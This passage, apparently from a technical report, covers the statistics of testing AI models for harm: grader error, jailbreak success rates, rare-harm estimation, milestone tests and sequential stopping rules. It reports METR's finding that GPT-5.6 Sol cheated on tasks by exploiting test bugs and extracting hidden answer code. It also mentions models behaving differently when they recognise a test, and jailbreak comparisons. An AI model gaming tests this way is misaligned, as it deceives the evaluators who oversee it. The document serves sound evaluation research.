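Suppose an acceptable model produces 10,000 outputs, 20 of which are harmful. A grader with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags about 116 outputs, and the experts find that 16 of them are harmful. They then check 400 of the 9,884 unflagged outputs. Four of the unflagged outputs are harmful, but there is an 85% chance that none of the four is in the sample. If the sample is clean, the developer can be 95% confident that the grader missed at most 72 harmful outputs, for a total of at most 88, or 0.88%. The experts have checked 516 outputs instead of 10,000. (The bound on the model's underlying harm rate is slightly higher, because the 10,000 outputs are themselves a sample.)

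Now suppose that 100 of the 10,000 outputs are harmful and the grader catches only 20 of them. Experts who check the flagged outputs will confirm a harm rate of 0.2%, which is what they would expect from an acceptable model and a perfect grader. They cannot find the other 80 harmful outputs this way, because the grader never flagged them. A random sample of 400 unflagged outputs has a 96% chance of including at least one of the 80, but a sample of 100 has only a 56% chance. Because checking flagged outputs protects only against false positives, the review's protection against false negatives depends on how many unflagged outputs the experts sample.

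Stricter limits require much larger samples. To show that fewer than ten of the 10,000 outputs are harmful, experts would need to check about 2,600 unflagged outputs and find no harm in any of them, even if every flagged output were harmless.

The sample also has to be random. If experts choose the unflagged outputs that look most suspicious, they may find more harm, but they cannot use the result to estimate how much harm is in the rest. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes on this problem. Hiding the grader's verdict from the experts also helps, because seeing it tends to bias reviewers towards agreeing with it. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the verdict.

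### Can attack success rates be compared?

Testers often report adversarial test results as an attack success rate, the share of attacks that a grader judges successful. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many comparisons of these rates are misleading. A comparison is meaningful only if the two rates measure comparable things and each measures its target accurately.

Their example of the first problem is a comparison of two jailbreak methods on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat model. One method had a success rate of 89% and the other 31%. But for the first method, the researchers sampled 392 responses to each prompt and scored the most promising one, while for the second they sampled only one. A prompt with a 1% chance of producing a harmful response on each attempt has a 98% chance of producing at least one in 392 attempts.

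Chouldechova and colleagues also tested repeated sampling without a jailbreak. They gave the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat model the 160 prompts from the earlier study and sampled 50 responses to each at a setting that makes responses more random. The grader labeled at least one response harmful for 83% of the prompts. The best jailbreak in the earlier study had a success rate of 88% on that model with a similar number of attempts. The two studies used different graders, so the comparison is approximate.

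A rate based on one response is closer to the risk from an ordinary user, while a rate based on hundreds is closer to the risk from a persistent attacker. A developer should not apply a pass mark chosen for one rate to the other.

The second problem is that a grader's error rates may differ between models, which can make a comparison unfair even when the grader is equally accurate on both. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each have a true success rate of 50%, and the grader labels 80% of each model's outputs correctly. The grader catches 76% of the first model's harmful outputs and falsely flags 16% of its harmless ones, so the first model's expected observed rate is 46%. For the second model, those figures are 90% and 30%, so its expected observed rate is 60%.

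Changing the grader can reverse which of two models appears more vulnerable to jailbreaks. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based grader gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the researchers used ChatGPT as the grader, the rates were 64% and 36%.

A grader doesn't always favour one model. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the grader came from the same company as one of the four models under test, which might have made it more lenient towards that model. Its average error was almost the same for that model (−4.1 percentage points) as for the other three (−3.9 points). Developers can run the same check. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the grader's performance separately for each model and each jailbreak method.

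The critique's examples involve older models, but the formula applies to any model. The formula also matters to a developer testing only one model, because the verdict depends on whether the harm rate is above or below a fixed limit. A grader that inflates every model's rate equally may rank models correctly but cause an acceptable one to fail.

Chouldechova and colleagues do not object to red-teaming that is meant to find examples of harm rather than to measure a rate.

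### Mistakes and disagreements

A grader makes a mistake if its label does not follow the written rule. But two careful experts can disagree because the rule is vague or because they have different views about what is harmful. One way to tell mistakes from these disagreements is to ask the experts to discuss the outputs they labeled differently. If one of them changes a label after rereading the rule, the original label was probably a mistake. If neither does, a better grader will not resolve the disagreement.

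The correction for grader error does not deal with this kind of disagreement. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree on the true label or have settled their differences through a procedure fixed in advance.

*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a model grader with three experts in a test of chemical and biological risks. The experts and the grader used a 100-point scale to score how well a model resisted repeated attempts to get dangerous help ("defence") and how usable the dangerous content was when the model did comply ("harm"). The experts mostly agreed with each other, with an intraclass correlation (where 1 is perfect agreement) of 0.91 for defence and 0.85 for harm.

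The model grader ranked the items in broadly the same order as the experts, with rank correlations of 0.78 for defence and 0.63 for harm. But it scored defence 23.8 points higher than the experts did, and harm 18.4 points higher. The inflated defence scores make models look safer than the experts think they are, and the inflated harm scores make them look more dangerous. If a developer counted outputs as harmful at a score of 50 or more, the grader would typically include an output that the experts scored at 35. Jin and colleagues therefore use the grader to rank models but not to measure absolute risk.

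The experts agreed closely, so most of the gap is probably grader error rather than reasonable disagreement. This may not be true of subjects such as hate speech and stereotyping, where people often dispute what is harmful. Model graders can also disagree with each other. Jin and colleagues found that graders from five model families agreed closely on defence but much less on harm.

Even complete agreement does not prove that the labels are right. Agarwal and colleagues point out that an automated system and its human auditors may misread a policy in the same way. A confidence interval does not reflect such an error.

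### The cheating problem in METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

In capability tests, people may disagree about what counts as success. METR (2026), a non-profit research organisation, faced this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before the model's release in June. METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

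GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways from its data.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
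|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Under the standard method, the upper end of the confidence interval is eight times the lower end. Counting the cheating attempts as successes instead of failures raises the estimate at least 24-fold, well outside that interval. The choice of scoring rule therefore affects the estimate more than sampling error does.

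Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model. The test suite already had few long tasks. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, only five of its 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more.

The best rule depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for testing whether the model can do the work as instructed. But the model might have been able to solve some of the tasks it cheated on honestly, so this rule can lead to a false negative. Counting cheating as success credits the model with engineering skill it may not have, which can lead to a false positive.

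METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research.

### Rules to settle before testing

The simplest remedy is for the developer to settle the definition, rubric, cut-off and grader version before testing, and to decide how to treat likely borderline cases, such as an output that begins with a refusal and then gives the dangerous information. This prevents the developer from choosing whichever rule gives the preferred verdict, but it doesn't guarantee that the rule is good. METR already had a standard rule for cheating and still did not trust the result.

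Reporting results under several definitions of harm shows how much the verdict depends on the definition. Suppose that in 775 trials, one output is harmful under a narrow definition, three under a moderate one and nine under a broad one. The 95% upper bounds are 0.6%, just under 1%, and 2.0%. The model passes under the first two definitions and fails under the third, so the verdict depends on whether the six additional outputs really are harmful, which experts can then examine.

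A developer could also require the model to pass under every definition. As with the test for 20 different harms, this would need no correction for multiple testing, but it would make false positives more likely. Choosing the most favourable definition after seeing the results would make false negatives more likely.

Some outputs are much worse than others, so testers can weight them by severity. If a mild harm has a weight of 1 and a severe one has a weight of 100, a single severe output counts for more than 50 mild ones, as it probably should. But the weighted total depends heavily on a few rare events. A model that does severe harm in 0.2% of trials has a 21% chance of doing no severe harm in 775 trials. The pass marks calculated for simple counts also no longer apply, and people may disagree about the weights.

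Jin and colleagues report how often a model complies with harmful requests separately from how dangerous its output is when it does. A developer deciding whether to release a model could similarly set a separate pass mark for each level of severity. The model would have to meet all of them, so a low number of mild harms could not make up for a severe one.

Some disputes about what counts as harmful will remain however large the test is. Suppose experts agree that 0.4% of a model's outputs are harmful but disagree about another 0.8%. With 100,000 trials, the 95% interval is about 0.36% to 0.44% if the disputed outputs do not count and 1.13% to 1.27% if they do. The first interval is below the 1% limit and the second is above it. More trials would narrow both intervals but would not show which definition to use. Choosing a definition means deciding which outcomes to prevent, and it makes sense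 for whoever sets the loss ratio to do this before the test begins.

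## Harms too rare to count directly

Even with an agreed definition of harm and a perfect grader, some harms are too rare to show up in a test. Suppose one output in a million is harmful. A developer who runs 10,000 independent trials has a 99% chance of seeing no harmful outputs. Angell, Singhal and colleagues point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) that people query language models billions of times a day. At this rate of harm, every billion queries would produce about 1,000 harmful outputs.

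By the rule of three, it takes about three million trials with no observed harm to rule out a harm rate of one in a million or higher with 95% confidence. A developer who can't run that many trials needs a different kind of evidence.

### The feasibility limit

Kaur derives the lowest harm rate at which a clean test can still provide a given strength of evidence. Let p be the unacceptable rate, and let r be the acceptable rate divided by the unacceptable one (0.2 in the running example). A model at the unacceptable rate produces n clean trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and a model at the acceptable rate does so with probability (1 − rp)ⁿ. The likelihood ratio of a clean test is therefore

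[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]ⁿ

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the logarithm of this ratio is about −np(1 − r). The developer needs the ratio to be no higher than τ, the value that the release rule sets from the loss ratio and the prior odds. That requires np(1 − r) to be at least −ln(τ). If the developer can run at most N_max trials, the lowest rate that meets the requirement is

p_min ≈ −ln(τ) / (N_max(1 − r))

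Kaur's example uses 100,000 trials and sets both r and τ to 0.5, which gives a limit of 0.0014%, or about 1 in 72,000. A τ of 0.5 is a weak requirement, since a clean test need only halve the odds of harm. At a rate of one in a million, 100,000 clean trials would lower the odds by only 5%.

The next table gives the limit for 100,000 trials at other values of τ. A τ of 0.09 corresponds to a loss ratio of 100 and a 10% prior probability of harm.

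| r | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.09 | τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 144,000 | 1 in 42,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.2 | 1 in 115,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 17,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 72,000 | 1 in 21,000 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 0.9 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 4,200 | 1 in 2,200 |

The limit set by what Kaur calls an impossibility theorem depends on both r and the testing budget. Raising r from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the limit five times as high, because the two kinds of model then behave so similarly that a clean test hardly distinguishes them. A million trials would lower every limit in the table tenfold. A developer might well afford that many short prompts with an automated grader, but not that many agent runs or expert campaigns. Checking the grader's work would add to the cost, since a grader with 99.9% specificity would flag about 1,000 harmless outputs in a million.

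The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. If the 100,000 prompts come in families of ten with an intra-cluster correlation of 0.1, the beta-binomial model raises Kaur's limit from 1 in 72,000 to about 1 in 50,000.

If a harm is too rare for a test to detect, a developer can sometimes count near misses as well, to raise the measured rate to a detectable level. This helps only if near misses are also much more common in harmful models than in acceptable ones.

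Nobody has reliable figures for how often harms such as help with biological weapons occur, so Kaur does not claim that any particular harm falls below the limit. If one does, Kaur argues, evaluators should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence.

### A clean result against one harmful output

Kaur shows that the harm rate determines whether a single harmful output is more informative than any number of harmless ones. The table gives likelihood ratios for a test of 520 prompts in which the acceptable harm rate is half the unacceptable one.

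| Unacceptable rate | No harmful outputs | One harmful output | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.073 | 0.15 | Clean result |
| 0.5% | 0.27 | 0.54 | Clean result |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 1.54 | One harmful output |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 1.95 | One harmful output |
| 0.001% | 0.997 | 1.99 | One harmful output |

If the unacceptable rate is 1%, a harmful model would produce about five harmful outputs on average. A clean result, with no harmful outputs, divides the odds that the model is harmful by about 14, and a single harmful output still divides them by about seven. If the unacceptable rate is 0.1%, either kind of model is likely to give a clean result, which lowers the odds by only 23%, whereas one harmful output raises them by 54%. A clean result and a single harmful output are equally strong evidence at a rate of about 0.13%, or 1 in 750. In a larger test, they are equally strong at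 a lower rate, so a clean result remains the stronger evidence for rarer harms.

In the bottom rows, one harmful output only about doubles the odds, because the calculation considers just two possible harm rates and one is twice the other. But one harmful output in 520 trials would be very unlikely at either rate in the last row. The exact 95% lower bound on the harm rate is about 1 in 10,000, ten times the rate that the developer considered unacceptable, so the true rate is probably higher than both rates in that row.

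A harmful output that testers can reproduce proves the model can cause the harm, but does not show how often the harm will occur in use. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, give the example of an aircraft warning system that sounds too late at a certain combination of altitude, descent rate and terrain. Finding the combination proves the fault exists, but a certification authority also needs to know how often aircraft encounter those conditions. If a single occurrence of a harm would be catastrophic, proof that the model can cause it may be enough to withhold the model.

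### Tests that separate harmful from acceptable models

Most prompts in a benchmark provide little evidence about a rare harm, since even a harmful model will usually pass them. A skilled red-team campaign may provide much more. Let q₁ be the probability that a campaign elicits the harm from a harmful model, and q₀ the probability that it does so from an acceptable one. The likelihood ratio of a campaign that finds nothing is

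(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

In Kaur's example, q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, so the ratio is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. Kaur expresses this as 3.17 bits of evidence, where each bit halves the odds of harm. A benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence if the unacceptable rate were 0.1% and the acceptable rate 0.05%. Two clean campaigns give a ratio of 0.012, which is low enough for release if the loss ratio is 100 and the prior probability of harm is 10%.

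A clean campaign can be weak evidence even if the campaign has a high success rate against harmful models. If it also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, a clean campaign has a ratio of only 0.67, and five of them together provide less evidence than one in the first example. If it succeeds equally often against harmful and acceptable models, a clean campaign provides no evidence. These rates are illustrations, and Kaur does not estimate them for any real procedure.

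Testers measure q₁ by running the campaign on a positive control, and q₀ by running it on a model they have good reason to consider acceptable. Each model needs more than a handful of runs. Suppose the campaign succeeds in nine of ten runs on the harmful control and one of ten on the acceptable model. The 95% bounds are then at least 61% for q₁ and at most 39% for q₀, and using those bounds raises the ratio for a clean campaign from 0.11 to 0.65. With 90 and 10 successes in 100 runs each, the same cautious calculation gives about 0.20.

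An unrepresentative control can cause a false negative. Suppose a developer trains a control model to give dangerous help freely, and the test campaign catches it 90% of the time. The new model has the same ability, but it is harder to bring out, and the campaign would find it only 30% of the time. After three clean campaigns, the developer believes that a harmful model had a 0.1% chance of escaping detection, when the chance was really 34%. If the prior probability of harm was 10%, it is now about 3.7%, but the developer calculates 0.011%. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test could produce the same error.

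The campaigns must also be independent. Kaur requires each one to start afresh, with a different operator or random seed and no shared information. Three campaigns by people trained in the same techniques may all miss the same weakness.

### Measuring the risk of a single prompt

Angell and colleagues gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to measure how much harm repeated sampling can reveal. With one response per request, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 responses per request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74%. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

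Some of that increase could come from the grader's mistakes, because one false flag in 10,000 responses is enough to count a request as harmful. But for 82% of the requests to Olmo, the grader flagged none of the 10,000 responses, so it cannot have flagged ordinary refusals very often.

Taking 10,000 samples for every prompt takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activity towards the pattern that harmful examples produce. They sample responses from the unsafe version and give each harmful response a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. A harmful response that is 1,000 times as likely from the unsafe version therefore counts as a thousandth of a harmful response. The average of these weights, with harmless responses counted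 as zero, estimates the original model's probability of giving a harmful response.

With 500 samples, importance sampling could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. At that rate, ordinary sampling would find no harm in 500 responses 95% of the time. Across the benchmarks, importance sampling matched the results of ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

The unsafe version has to produce the same kinds of harmful responses as the original. If the original sometimes does harm in a way the unsafe version almost never does, the estimate will usually be too low. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so most outside evaluators cannot use it on a commercial model.

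A low estimate for one prompt is also weak evidence about similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective at eliciting harm. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama 3.1 8B's estimated probability of a harmful response was about 1 in 8 million. The highest estimate among the rewordings was 28%.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

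Estimates for individual prompts can help a developer forecast what will happen when many more people use the model. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a prompt's elicitation probability as the probability that the prompt produces the harm. The highest elicitation probability in a set of prompts tends to rise as the set grows, and the researchers found that this rise often follows a regular pattern.

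One forecasting method takes the probability p that a prompt elicits the harmful behavior and converts it into a score, −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the very small values. It then takes the ten highest scores in the test and fits a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extending the line gives a forecast of the riskiest prompt's score in a larger set.

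For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸, and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10⁻⁶. If the pattern is a straight line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the exponent by 0.75. The forecast is 10⁻⁴·⁵, or about 1 in 30,000, for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts and about 1 in 2,400 for the riskiest of 100,000. The developer can make this forecast even if the test produced no harmful output.

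Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability that a model would produce one specific harmful sentence. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

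Anthropic's summary of the research, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, highlights the 86% figure, but the share across all test sizes was 72%. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the remaining 28% of forecasts must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the scores. For a developer with a high loss ratio, overestimating the risk is the less harmful error.

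The deployments in these experiments were also small enough to test directly. Forecasting from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones would extend a line fitted to ten points across six orders of magnitude, about twice as far as the study's longest forecasts.

The main assumption is that the test prompts and the real ones come from the same distribution, including its extreme tail. Suppose one real prompt in 50,000 uses an unusual encoding that defeats the model's training. A test of 1,000 prompts has only a 2% chance of including one, so the line would almost always be fitted to ordinary prompts alone. In 100 million uses, about 2,000 prompts would use the encoding. The tail can also change after release, when attackers discover and share a new jailbreak.

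### Splitting an attack into milestones

Some harms require an AI agent to complete a long sequence of steps, such as setting up its own servers and acquiring money. Testers may never see an agent complete the whole sequence, but they can set up the situation at each milestone, start the agent there, and see whether it reaches the next one.

Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, work out what such a test can show if every run fails. Their example has four milestones with ten failed runs at each. If all four milestones are equally difficult, the 97.5% upper bound on the chance of passing any one of them is 8.8%. The chance of passing all four in a row is then at most 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 17,000. Forty failed attempts at the whole sequence would give an upper bound of 8.8%, so splitting the task gives a much tighter bound from the same number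 of runs.

After release, the agent may try many times, and the risk then depends on what it loses when it fails. Suppose the developer wants the agent to have at most a 1% chance of completing the sequence, and counts each try at one milestone as an attempt.

| What a failure costs the agent | Attempts for which the test supports a 1% limit |
|---|---|
| All progress | 169, or 185 with a computer-assisted proof |
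| Only the failed attempt | 10 |

If each failure resets the agent's progress, it has to pass four milestones in a row. The researchers put an upper limit on its chance of success by multiplying the chance of four straight passes by the number of attempts on which such a run could end, which is 166 out of 169. An agent that keeps its progress needs only four passes in total. With an 8.8% chance of passing each milestone, it would complete the sequence within 169 attempts more than 99.9% of the time. A developer who wrongly assumes that failure resets progress could therefore clear a very dangerous agent.

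The calculation also fails if success at one milestone makes success at the others more likely. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of finding a strategy that works at every milestone, and otherwise always fails. If the runs in the test are independent, there is a 13% chance that all forty fail. Multiplying the four 5% probabilities gives a 1 in 160,000 chance of success, but the true chance is 5%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues rule out this kind of dependence by assuming that an agent's chance at each milestone never exceeds its chance in the test, whatever happened earlier. Their test does not check this assumption. The agent might also reach the goal by a route with different milestones. The researchers cite earlier work in which milestone tests underestimated how often agents completed whole tasks.

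Statisticians use a similar idea, called splitting, to estimate the probability of a rare output. A probability of one in a million can be split into six steps, each with a probability of one in ten, which is high enough to measure. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, apply a related method as the model writes, repeatedly shifting more of the sampling budget to partial outputs that seem likely to become harmful. This would help little with a harm that the earlier text gives no sign of.

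The best estimation method can depend on how much worse it is to underestimate a probability than to overestimate it. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared methods on small models, for outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Methods that searched through possible inputs often found none that triggered the output and so estimated its probability as zero. The researchers' own splitting method was generally more accurate when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, but a rival method that tended to overestimate could do better when they penalised underestimates much more heavily.

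### Test prompts unlike real use

For a rare harm, even a small mismatch between test prompts and real ones can matter. Suppose a test covers 99.9% of real use, where the model never does harm, but misses the other 0.1%, where the harm rate is 1%. The overall rate is 1 in 100,000, or about 1,000 harmful outputs in 100 million uses. Kaur argues more generally that, without an assumption linking test prompts to real ones, a clean result places no upper limit on harm in use.

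OpenAI has tried to close this gap by testing on real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, take conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, have the new model write the next response, and count how often it misbehaves. According to The Decoder, the study used about 1.3 million conversations and four GPT-5 series models. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before seeing any data from actual use.

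Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between predicted and actual rates across 60 combinations of model and type of misbehaviour. That is encouraging, but a high correlation is easier to achieve when some types of misbehaviour are far more common than others, and it would remain high even if every forecast were too low by the same factor. A harder test is whether the simulation predicts better than assuming that each rate will stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation beat this assumption for eight of the 11 types of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine whose rates changed less.

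Outside evaluators rarely have access to private conversations. OpenAI also tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations, and reports that it predicted real failure rates surprisingly well.

Even with realistic prompts, developers can test too few responses to reliably observe very rare harms. A harm that occurs once in a million responses would be absent from 100,000 replayed conversations about 90% of the time. Old conversations also cannot include attacks that people invent after the new model's release, or uses that only its new abilities make possible. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities on real prompts after release, so that a developer can update the forecast and respond before the harm occurs.

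## Sequential tests with limits on both errors

The plans described so far fix the number of trials in advance. A developer watching the results will often want to stop sooner, either because the model looks safe or because it has already produced several harmful outputs. A sequential test allows this and still limits both errors, provided the developer sets the stopping rule before the first trial.

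### Stopping when the results look good

Suppose the developer plans 913 trials with a pass mark of four, which limits the false negative rate to 5%. During the trials, the developer also checks the model against the smaller plans with the same limit, and clears it as soon as it passes one. The table shows the results for a model with a harm rate of 1%.

| Trials so far | Harmful outputs allowed | False negative rate of this plan alone | Chance of clearance at this check or an earlier one |
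|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 5% | 5.0% |
| 473 | 1 | 5% | 7.6% |
| 628 | 2 | 5% | 9.3% |
| 773 | 3 | 5% | 10.7% |
| 913 | 4 | 5% | 11.8% |

Each check gives a harmful model another chance to pass by luck. A model that passes by luck at 299 trials might well have failed at 913, but the developer stops testing once it passes. Five checks at a 5% limit therefore produce a false negative rate of nearly 12%.

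*Sequential Analysis*, a textbook chapter, gives figures for the size of this effect that Peter Armitage and colleagues published in 1969. With equally spaced looks at the data, a nominal 5% Type I error rate rises to 14.2% after five looks, 37.4% after 100 and 53% after 1,000. For ten looks, the rate is nearly 20%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. The extra errors are false negatives if the null hypothesis is that the model is harmful, and false positives if it is that the model is acceptable.

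### Wald's test

The statistician Abraham Wald found a way to look after every trial. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, keeps a running total of the evidence and stops when it reaches one of two boundaries. The total is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. After n trials with k harmful outputs, it is

Λ = k · ln(p_u / p_s) + (n − k) · ln[(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]

The developer clears the model when Λ falls to ln(b / (1 − a)), flags it when Λ rises to ln((1 − b) / a), and otherwise runs another trial.

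The boundaries follow from the two error limits. Suppose the developer clears a model only when the likelihood ratio is at most B. Every sequence of results that leads to clearance is at most B times as probable for a harmful model as for an acceptable one, so the overall chance of clearing a harmful model is at most B times the chance of clearing an acceptable one. The developer wants these chances to be b and 1 − a, respectively, which gives B = b / (1 − a). The same argument for flags gives the upper boundary, (1 − b) / a.

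In the running example, each clean trial lowers Λ by 0.00805 and each harmful output raises it by ln 5, or 1.61. If the developer tolerates 1% false negatives and 10% false positives, the clearing boundary is ln(0.01/0.9), or −4.50, and the flagging boundary is ln(0.99/0.1), or 2.29.

The test clears a model after 560 trials if none produces a harmful output. Each harmful output raises the number of clean trials needed by about 200, to 760 after one and 960 after two. The test never flags a model for a single harmful output. It flags a model at the second harmful output if at most 115 clean trials have occurred by then, and at the third if at most 315 have.

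Wald's formula for the average length of the test divides the average final value of Λ by its average change per trial. It gives 794 trials for an acceptable model and 274 for a harmful one. These figures are too low because they rely on the test ending exactly on a boundary, whereas a harmful output moves Λ so far that Λ usually overshoots the boundary. Without this simplification, the averages are about 845 and 345 trials. The shortest fixed plan that meets the same limits takes 1,157 trials.

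The next table compares these unequal limits with limits of 5% on both errors.

| | 1% false negatives, 10% false positives | 5% for both |
|---|---|---|
| Trials needed to clear a model with no harmful outputs | 560 | 366 |
| Most clean trials at which two harmful outputs flag a model | 115 | 34 |
| Average trials, acceptable model | 845 | 575 |
| Average trials, harmful model | 345 | 400 |
| Trials in the fixed plan | 1,157 | 913 |
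| Actual false negative rate | 1.04% | 5.1% |
| Actual false positive rate | 6.0% | 2.9% |

When the limit on false negatives is stricter than the limit on false positives, the test takes longer to clear models and flags them sooner. On average, harmful models fail sooner than they would under equal limits, and acceptable models undergo most of the extra testing.

The overshoot also explains why the actual false positive rates are well below their limits. The false negative rates are slightly above theirs, because Wald's boundaries guarantee only that this rate stays below b / (1 − a), which is 1.1% in the first column. A developer who has promised a false negative rate of at most 1% can use ln(b) as the clearing boundary instead, which requires 13 more clean trials.

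Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer trials on average for a model at exactly the harmful rate or exactly the acceptable rate. The proof doesn't cover models at other rates. With the 1% and 10% limits, a model with a harm rate of 0.5% takes about 990 trials on average, because the evidence from its clean trials and harmful outputs nearly cancels out, and it passes 38% of the time.

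The average also doesn't show how long some tests run. About 22% of acceptable models would need more trials than the fixed plan, and the test has no maximum length. A developer with a limited budget can set a maximum and flag any model that reaches it. This cannot increase false negatives, but it will flag some acceptable models.

### Looking a few times

Checking the results after every trial is impractical when testers run prompts in large batches or a committee has to review the results. Medical researchers usually check the results of a clinical trial only a few times, after successive groups of patients, in what they call a group-sequential design. They make the test at each check stricter than a single test would be, so that the overall error rate stays at the chosen level.

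The Bonferroni correction would lower a 5% limit to 1% at each of five looks. *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, a chapter on clinical trials, explains that such corrections are too strict for repeated looks because each look includes the data from the earlier ones. In the 1970s, the statistician Stuart Pocock calculated a limit that allows for this overlap and is the same for every look. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed limits that start very strict and loosen towards the end. The next table gives both sets of limits for five equally spaced looks, a two-sided test and an overall limit of 5%.

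| Look | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 0.84% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 4.1% |

Pocock's limits make early stopping more likely than O'Brien and Fleming's, which allow it only when the early evidence is overwhelming. This early strictness lets O'Brien and Fleming's final test use a threshold only slightly stricter than it would be without interim analyses.

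A harm test can use the same idea. A developer using the fixed plan of 1,157 trials with a pass mark of four could add one early chance to clear the model. If the early rule is no harmful outputs in 459 trials, which would meet the 1% limit on its own, the overall false negative rate rises to 1.8%. If the rule is no harmful outputs in 700 trials, the overall rate rises only to 1.04%, and adding fewer than ten trials to the end of the plan brings it back below 1%. A quarter of acceptable models would still be cleared early.

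These designs assume a fixed schedule, which testing teams may not keep to. Error spending allows the timing of looks to change. The developer decides in advance how much of the error limit to use up by each stage, for example a tenth by the halfway point and the rest by the end. If a look comes after 60% of the trials instead of 50%, the statistician calculates its boundary from the same spending plan. The timing of the looks must not depend on the results, because a developer who brings the next look forward when results are good could again stop the test on a lucky run.

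### Stopping early only for harm

With a high loss ratio, a developer may want to stop early to flag a model but never to clear one. The easiest way is to stop a fixed-length test once the model is certain to be flagged. In the 1,157-trial plan, that happens at the fifth harmful output, so stopping there changes neither error rate. Testing then takes about 500 trials on average for a harmful model and about 1,135 for an acceptable one.

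Testers can also add an earlier flagging boundary, such as two harmful outputs in the first hundred trials. Extra chances to flag a model can only lower the false negative rate, but they raise the false positive rate, so the developer has to include them when calculating the false positive rate.

Benchmarks often cover several kinds of harm, and running the full test before clearing a model also ensures that it is tested for all of them. If the prompts about fraud come first and those about weapons last, a model could reach a clearing boundary before anyone had asked it about weapons. Stopping early to flag a model as harmful doesn't create this risk, and it can prevent injury when the test itself is dangerous, as in the AI Security Institute's July 2026 cyber tests, where agents targeted real people. The developer may still want more trials after the flag to learn what needs fixing, but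 these don't affect the verdict.

Some researchers design tests that can flag a problem but never rule one out. *Learning to be safe, in finite time* (2020) studies machines whose safety is unknown, and uses the upper half of Wald's test to declare one unsafe once the likelihood ratio is high enough. The test eventually catches every unsafe machine, and with probability 1 − α it never flags a machine that is safe by a stated margin. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) offers a similar guarantee for detecting a change in a language model's behaviour. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α, and a real change eventually triggers an alarm under certain conditions on how the detector learns.

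Such tests are better suited to monitoring after release than to deciding whether to release a model. A model that has not yet triggered an alarm may still be harmful, so the developer also needs a rule for how much testing without an alarm is enough to clear it.

### Savings reported for language models

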